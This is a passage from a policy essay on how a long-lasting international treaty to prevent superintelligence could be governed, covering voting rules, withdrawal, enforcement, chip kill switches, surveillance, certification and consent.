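The two powers would also supervise AI research in every member country. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments unfiltered. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to open its code and data to these inspectors, but Brazil would have no similar right to inspect or stop training runs at American or Chinese laboratories. Many states might tolerate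 this for a decade in return for safety, but fewer would accept it for a century.

Scher and colleagues say their Council follows the example of the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear inspections. That board has 35 members, decides most questions by majority and reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, so its membership can change as countries catch up. A council with two named members can change its membership only if both agree. The United Nations Security Council is a discouraging precedent. It has had the same five permanent seats since 1945, and each holder can veto any amendment to change them.

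Drafters could instead give a seat to any state that passes a stated test, and repeat the test every ten years. Requiring a large share of the world's AI chips would reward governments for buying chips. Requiring payments to the inspection budget would be safer, though it would favour rich states.

Hausenloy and colleagues want their consortium to promise early that every country may join, but they admit that wide membership makes secrets harder to keep. They would therefore include as many states as possible in the moratorium and only a few in the most advanced research. This might keep the secrets safer, but most members would be voting on work they could not see.

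Plan A has hardly any voting rules. In its story, American regulators want to ban a promising method, found by a Chinese company, that lets AI keep learning after release. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project argues that governments would hesitate to sign such a deal, because agreements are supposed to settle disputes without brute force. One of the plan's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would happily adopt a better design. He thinks open research and a mutual threat would improve on the present situation even without a better design.

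The critic's example of a better design, the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, also shows how an indefinite body can fail. Appointments to its appeals court required consensus, and the United States blocked them. By December 2019, the court had too few judges to hear new cases. An AI treaty with similar rules could lose its inspectorate without anyone voting to abolish it.

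Members can also make it easier to stop the project than to raise its ceiling. Suppose five members each hold a key that can halt the project for 30 days. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly wanting a halt in a safe year and an 80% chance of recognising a real danger.

| Keys needed for a halt | Chance of a needless halt in a safe year | Chance of a halt when the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | Over 99.9% |
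| 2 | 2.3% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 94% |
| 5 | Almost zero | 33% |

If all five members must agree to stop, the project continues through two out of three real dangers. Requiring only two to agree gives almost full protection with few false alarms. The example assumes that members judge independently, but allies would often share the same intelligence and make the same mistakes. The MIRI draft lets the technical body pause a dangerous training run, but one Council member can veto that decision, so a government that wanted the run to continue could block the pause.

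### How a member leaves

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give three months' notice and explain its reasons. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, citing what it saw as hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution, and claimed that it had only one day of notice left to serve. Finke notes that many states do not recognise this withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and has kept its arsenal despite sanctions. The treaty remains in force, and no other member has left.

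The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, had a similar clause that required six months' notice. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002. The main reason President George W. Bush gave was that the treaty kept his government from developing defences against terrorists and rogue states. He also said the world had changed since the Soviet collapse. Russia objected, but no crisis followed, and the two countries signed another arms agreement in May 2002. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as a response to the American withdrawal.

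Under both clauses, a state that wants to leave judges for itself whether its reasons are good enough. The consequences of leaving depended on who left. The other NPT members could carry on without North Korea, but the ABM Treaty had only two sides and ended when one of them withdrew. An AI agreement would probably survive the departure of a small state with few chips, but not that of the United States or China.

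Finke rates a withdrawal clause low on accuracy and verifiability but high on preserving sovereignty. He includes one in case an outside state that was far behind acquires enough chips to match the members, who would then need to be able to leave the agreement before that state finished its data centre. The fastest data centre construction so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than the notice period in roughly 70% of a sample of 86 international agreements. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave the clause out.

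Finke's reasoning deals only with a threat from outside, but the remaining members also have to worry about what the departing state will do. A state that left with 100,000 H100 chips could perform about 10^27 FLOP in four months at full theoretical speed, which is 1,000 times the MIRI limit. Finke also admits that construction may get faster, so a notice period based on today's building times could be wrong within a few years.

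Scher and colleagues would require a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving the treaty and to spend that time giving up its ability to build dangerous AI. It would have to destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or remove them from its territory. After it left, the members could still attack it if it began a forbidden project. A small state might comply under pressure. The United States or China would hardly surrender its chip industry to leave a treaty, and would be more likely to stop cooperating without notice.

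For an indefinite regime, a long notice period for ordinary departures and a separate emergency procedure would probably work better than either proposal. A government that discovered a dangerous outsider could convene the members within days, and they could respond jointly while the agreement stayed in force. Members should review the notice period every year so that it always exceeds the estimated breakout time. Because governments will most want more capable AI during wars, members could also copy a rule from the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, under which a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends.

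A country that left an exclusive project would also take home scientists who know its methods. Hausenloy and colleagues want project scientists to sign secrecy agreements, with imprisonment for breaking them, and to promise not to do similar work elsewhere. After a withdrawal, the scientists' own government would have to enforce those promises, and it might be the one hiring them. The members could reduce the damage by dividing the work so that no country's scientists know a complete training method.

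### Punishing a violation

Under the MIRI draft, a government that suspects another of cheating notifies it. The suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The Council can then demand more monitoring, order the state to give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, it can recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

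All of these Council decisions need consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The draft partly avoids this problem by letting any member take Protective Actions without the Council's approval if it has credible evidence and the action is necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not seize territory or try to change the government. The other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto any criticism of its own attack.

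Members could partly fix this by barring an accused state from voting on its own case. A great power might ignore the verdict, but the verdict would still matter. Finke expects powerful signatories to comply mainly to protect their reputations if nobody can physically shut down their chips.

The precedents Scher and colleagues cite are mostly attempts to stop weak states from building nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These precedents show that governments will attack a technology they fear, but they are little help in predicting how a nuclear power would react to an attack on its own data centres, even if it had promised in a treaty not to retaliate.

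### Threats that have to last for generations

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an idea from 2025, requires no treaty. If a state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its project by secretly corrupting its training runs or, at the extreme, by attacking its data centres. The idea's proponents think this threat already restrains the leading powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. But the threat works best against a project that everyone can see. Under an exclusive regime, the violators would be covert projects, and rivals would have to find them before sabotaging them.

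Plan A's version, mutually assured compute destruction, depends on consent. Each power would place its data centres within the other's reach and could also hold kill switches for the other's chips, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Forethought describes a version in which American chips need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. This makes the threat more credible, because China would only have to stop sending messages, whereas bombing a data centre requires a deliberate decision to attack. Scher and colleagues mention similar switches as an option but leave them out of their draft, which uses only minimal deterrents.

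The critic of the AI Futures Project doubts that either side would press the switch for the right reason. In nuclear deterrence, radar can show that missiles are coming, and each side knows that the other can see them. The warning of an AI breakout would be more like a panel of experts who often disagree concluding that a launch may have happened. A country that depended less on AI than its rival could also gain by destroying everyone's chips, and an unstable leader might do it in an unrelated dispute. Friedman argues more generally that making both sides vulnerable does not by itself make them stable.

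The threat to destroy the chips becomes harder to carry out over time. After 40 years of permitted AI, hospitals and power grids may depend on those chips. A leader in year 40 might hesitate to use the switch over a violation that looked small, even if a leader in year five would have used it. The later leader would also have grown up in a world where no superintelligence had harmed anyone, partly because the regime worked, and might doubt that the danger was real. As equipment ages and is replaced, every new generation of chips needs a working switch, and somebody has to look after the keys and show the other side that they still work.

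The threat could also cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. If a fault or misreading had a 0.5% chance of setting off the switches each year, the chance over 50 years would be 22%. Nuclear deterrence has lasted longer than 50 years, but it has had false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false.

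Members could make the threat more credible by making it smaller. If a state missed an inspection, its rival could withhold the messages for 1% of that state's chips for a week, and for more chips if the violation continued. A leader is far more likely to use such a penalty, and a false alarm would do limited damage. The treaty would have to list the penalties in advance, or each one would look like the start of a full shutdown.

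### Concentration of power

An exclusive project would hold the strongest AI that anyone is allowed to build. The agency protecting it would know where the world's large chip clusters are, track AI researchers and be able to call for attacks on violators. Domestic agencies would punish forbidden research, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity. Finke warns that a global project could become powerful relative to any single member state. An ambitious government, or a faction inside the project, would have good reason to try to capture these institutions.

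The number of people under surveillance would probably grow. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, around 70,000 people attend the leading conferences, and millions or tens of millions know at least the basics of AI. When dangerous training needs a huge data centre, officials can concentrate on those 5,000 researchers. If better methods made such training possible with a few hundred chips, officials would have to watch many more people and could end up keeping files on a large share of the world's programmers.

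Critics of Plan A object to a different kind of surveillance, in which inspectors would have physical access to the computers that run nearly all AI and could read what people type. The critic of the AI Futures Project notes that the plan guarantees privacy for up to 100,000 H100-equivalents of consumer use, while allowing up to 100 billion, a million times as many, without that protection. A commenter on the same critique argues that governments carrying out any plan meant to spread power could choose a slightly different plan that kept the power for themselves.

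*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, in Astral Codex Ten, replies that chip rules are ordinary regulation, like the rules for eggs or milk. Factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. This is a good answer about the chips, but it doesn't address the worry about people's conversations, because food regulation doesn't involve monitoring private communication. The plan's writer responded to that worry by saying that Plan A would still work acceptably with much more private use. He also thinks the alternatives are worse for surveillance, except perhaps a complete shutdown.

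Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse some tools in their draft agreement, such as centralised AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers, but they argue that the present course is far more dangerous for freedom. A company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and if it were aligned, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. The agreement would prevent this and give governments time to build better institutions. Scher and colleagues add that the United States already runs extensive surveillance programmes and restricts nuclear research, and that shared control, narrow powers and transparency would limit abuse.

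The reply compares the agreement with an unrestrained race, but members deciding whether to make the regime permanent need to compare it with one that ends after, say, 20 years. Suppose the chance that somebody permanently captures the regime's powers is 0.3% each year. The cumulative chance is then 6% over 20 years, 14% over 50 and 26% over 100. In the earlier invented example, holding for 50 years carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, against 30% for opening. If members consider permanent tyranny half as bad as extinction, the risk of capture would cancel about 7 points of that 10-point advantage.

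Scher and colleagues could answer that a temporary regime only postpones the race, which is true if nobody solves alignment in the meantime. But then no small group could control a superintelligence either. Members would therefore have to justify a permanent regime mainly by the risk of extinction, and accept that it might leave people less free than a temporary one would.

Members could set different default rules for the project's different powers. The capability ceiling could stay in place until members vote to raise it, while the powers to question researchers and read data would lapse every five years unless members renewed them. Section 702, the American law that allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad, has a similar expiry rule. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, but has had to argue publicly about abuses at each deadline. An AI treaty would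 also need a short grace period, so that a late vote did not leave inspectors without any powers.

### Keeping the project below its own ceiling

The project's own staff may be the most tempted to pass the ceiling. They would have the chips and the best models, and they would have been frustrated by the alignment problem for decades. Some would believe that one more increase in capability would solve it. Their governments might encourage them, particularly during a war or after rumours of a covert project elsewhere.

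Hausenloy and colleagues want a monitoring agency to make sure that their proposed laboratory follows the best safety techniques, but they don't say whether the agency or the laboratory would decide if a proof of safety was good enough. The history of nuclear power is a reason to settle this in advance. The United States Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics complained that it put promotion first. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory work to a separate commission.

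A separate certifying body would need its own budget. It should not hire people straight from the project, and its staff should not go to work there afterwards. If each chip needed a licence to perform a fixed number of operations, as Aguirre suggests, the body could also issue licences only for approved training runs. The project could still exceed the ceiling by hiding chips or misreporting what a run was for, but it could not do so simply by deciding to.

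Certifiers would have a bias of their own, since their jobs depend on the danger continuing. The treaty could guarantee them work or a pension if the limits end, and a panel from outside both bodies could review every refusal to certify. The members also need a way to inspect the project. The MIRI draft requires consensus on the Council for every surprise inspection and allows at most 20 a year in each country. For the exclusive project, one member's request should be enough to start an inspection, because the project would already have agreed to be open to all members.

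Scientists inside the project will often be the first to know about a violation. The two best-known designs conflict on what these scientists may disclose. Hausenloy and colleagues want strict secrecy agreements, while Scher and colleagues would void any contract that stops people from reporting violations and would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. A project could combine the two by punishing anyone who reveals training methods to outsiders and protecting anyone who reports a violation to the certifiers. The certifiers would then need a secure channel that the project's managers could not see.

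### Consent from people who never signed

Hausenloy and colleagues expect countries to join partly for a fair share of the benefits, including the gains from general-purpose systems that would automate much of the economy. If nobody solves alignment, those systems will never become available. States that gave up their own AI industries for a share of the gains would have received only medical discoveries and access to older models. The members would have to offer something else, such as free use of permitted AI, training for scientists or a share of the revenue from AI services.

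Some states would have little choice about joining. In the MIRI draft, countries that stay out may not own or operate, without supervision, AI chips that could lead to superintelligence, and they can face Protective Actions under rules they never accepted. A treaty normally creates no obligations under international law for a state that has not consented to it. Scher and colleagues argue that preventing superintelligence is self-defence because superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. They also propose a softer arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the United States, and could do something similar for AI.

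Friedman thinks plans like this underestimate countries outside the two great powers. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union control important parts of the chip industry, and they would bargain over exemptions, access to technology and security guarantees. Canada and Mongolia would also have interests as hosts of the great powers' data centres. These states could become more important over decades as chipmaking spreads, so if a treaty ignored them at first, its founders would have to offer them more for their cooperation later. States that join late should get the same rights as the founders. Otherwise a country that catches up in AI has a reason to stay outside and negotiate alone.

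After 40 years, about half the people alive would have been born after the treaty was signed. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson argued that "the earth belongs to the living" and that every constitution should expire after 19 years, roughly the length of a generation. James Madison objected that regular expiry would create dangerous gaps, and that people who live under a law without trying to repeal it can be taken to accept it. Applying Jefferson's rule to the treaty would bring back the dangers of a lapse, but Madison's argument about acceptance is less convincing when one foreign government can veto repeal.

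Scheduled reviews can give later generations a say without putting the whole regime at risk. The NPT's parties meet every five years. They failed to agree on a final statement in 2015 and 2022, but the treaty stayed in force because the meetings have no power to end it. But a review that can't change anything soon becomes a formality. Reviewers of an AI regime should have to answer a few questions within a fixed time, such as whether anyone has met the exit condition, whether the ceiling is still in the right place and whether the inspectors have abused their powers. Reopening the rest of the agreement would require a large majority.

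National parliaments could also vote every 20 years on whether to reaffirm their country's membership. A country that voted no would remain bound, but the other members would have to negotiate with it about its reasons, and it could then give notice of withdrawal in the ordinary way. The countries should vote in different years. If they all voted at once, companies and governments would prepare for that date much as they would for an expiry date.

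### Conditions for stability and their warning signs

At each review, members could check the regime against the conditions below. People who work for neither the project nor the inspectorate should look for the warning signs, because both organisations have reasons to overlook them. Members should repair the regime if one sign appears, but several within a decade would suggest that it is approaching collapse and that members should plan for that while they still can.

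| Condition for stability | Warning sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| The leading powers still prefer holding to a race | A government funds data centres that make sense only if the limits end |
| The states with votes are the ones that could break the ceiling | A state without a vote could train a forbidden system sooner than one with a vote |
| A member that wants change can get an answer | The same proposal fails at several reviews without published reasons, or a member withholds its budget payment |
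| Members can respond before a departing state breaks out | The estimated breakout time falls below the notice period |
| Small violations bring small penalties | Inspectors report breaches and nothing happens |
| Shutdown switches work, and both sides know it | Members postpone a test, or a new generation of chips arrives without switches |
| The project does not certify its own work | Certifiers approve every request, or former project managers run the certifying body |
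| Inspectors use their powers only for AI | Police use inspection records in unrelated cases, or the list of monitored researchers grows without new evidence of danger |
| Members gain more by staying in than by leaving | Chips or researchers move to countries outside the agreement |
| People born after the signing accept the reasons for it | Parliaments reaffirm by shrinking majorities, and officials justify the limits only by citing the founders |
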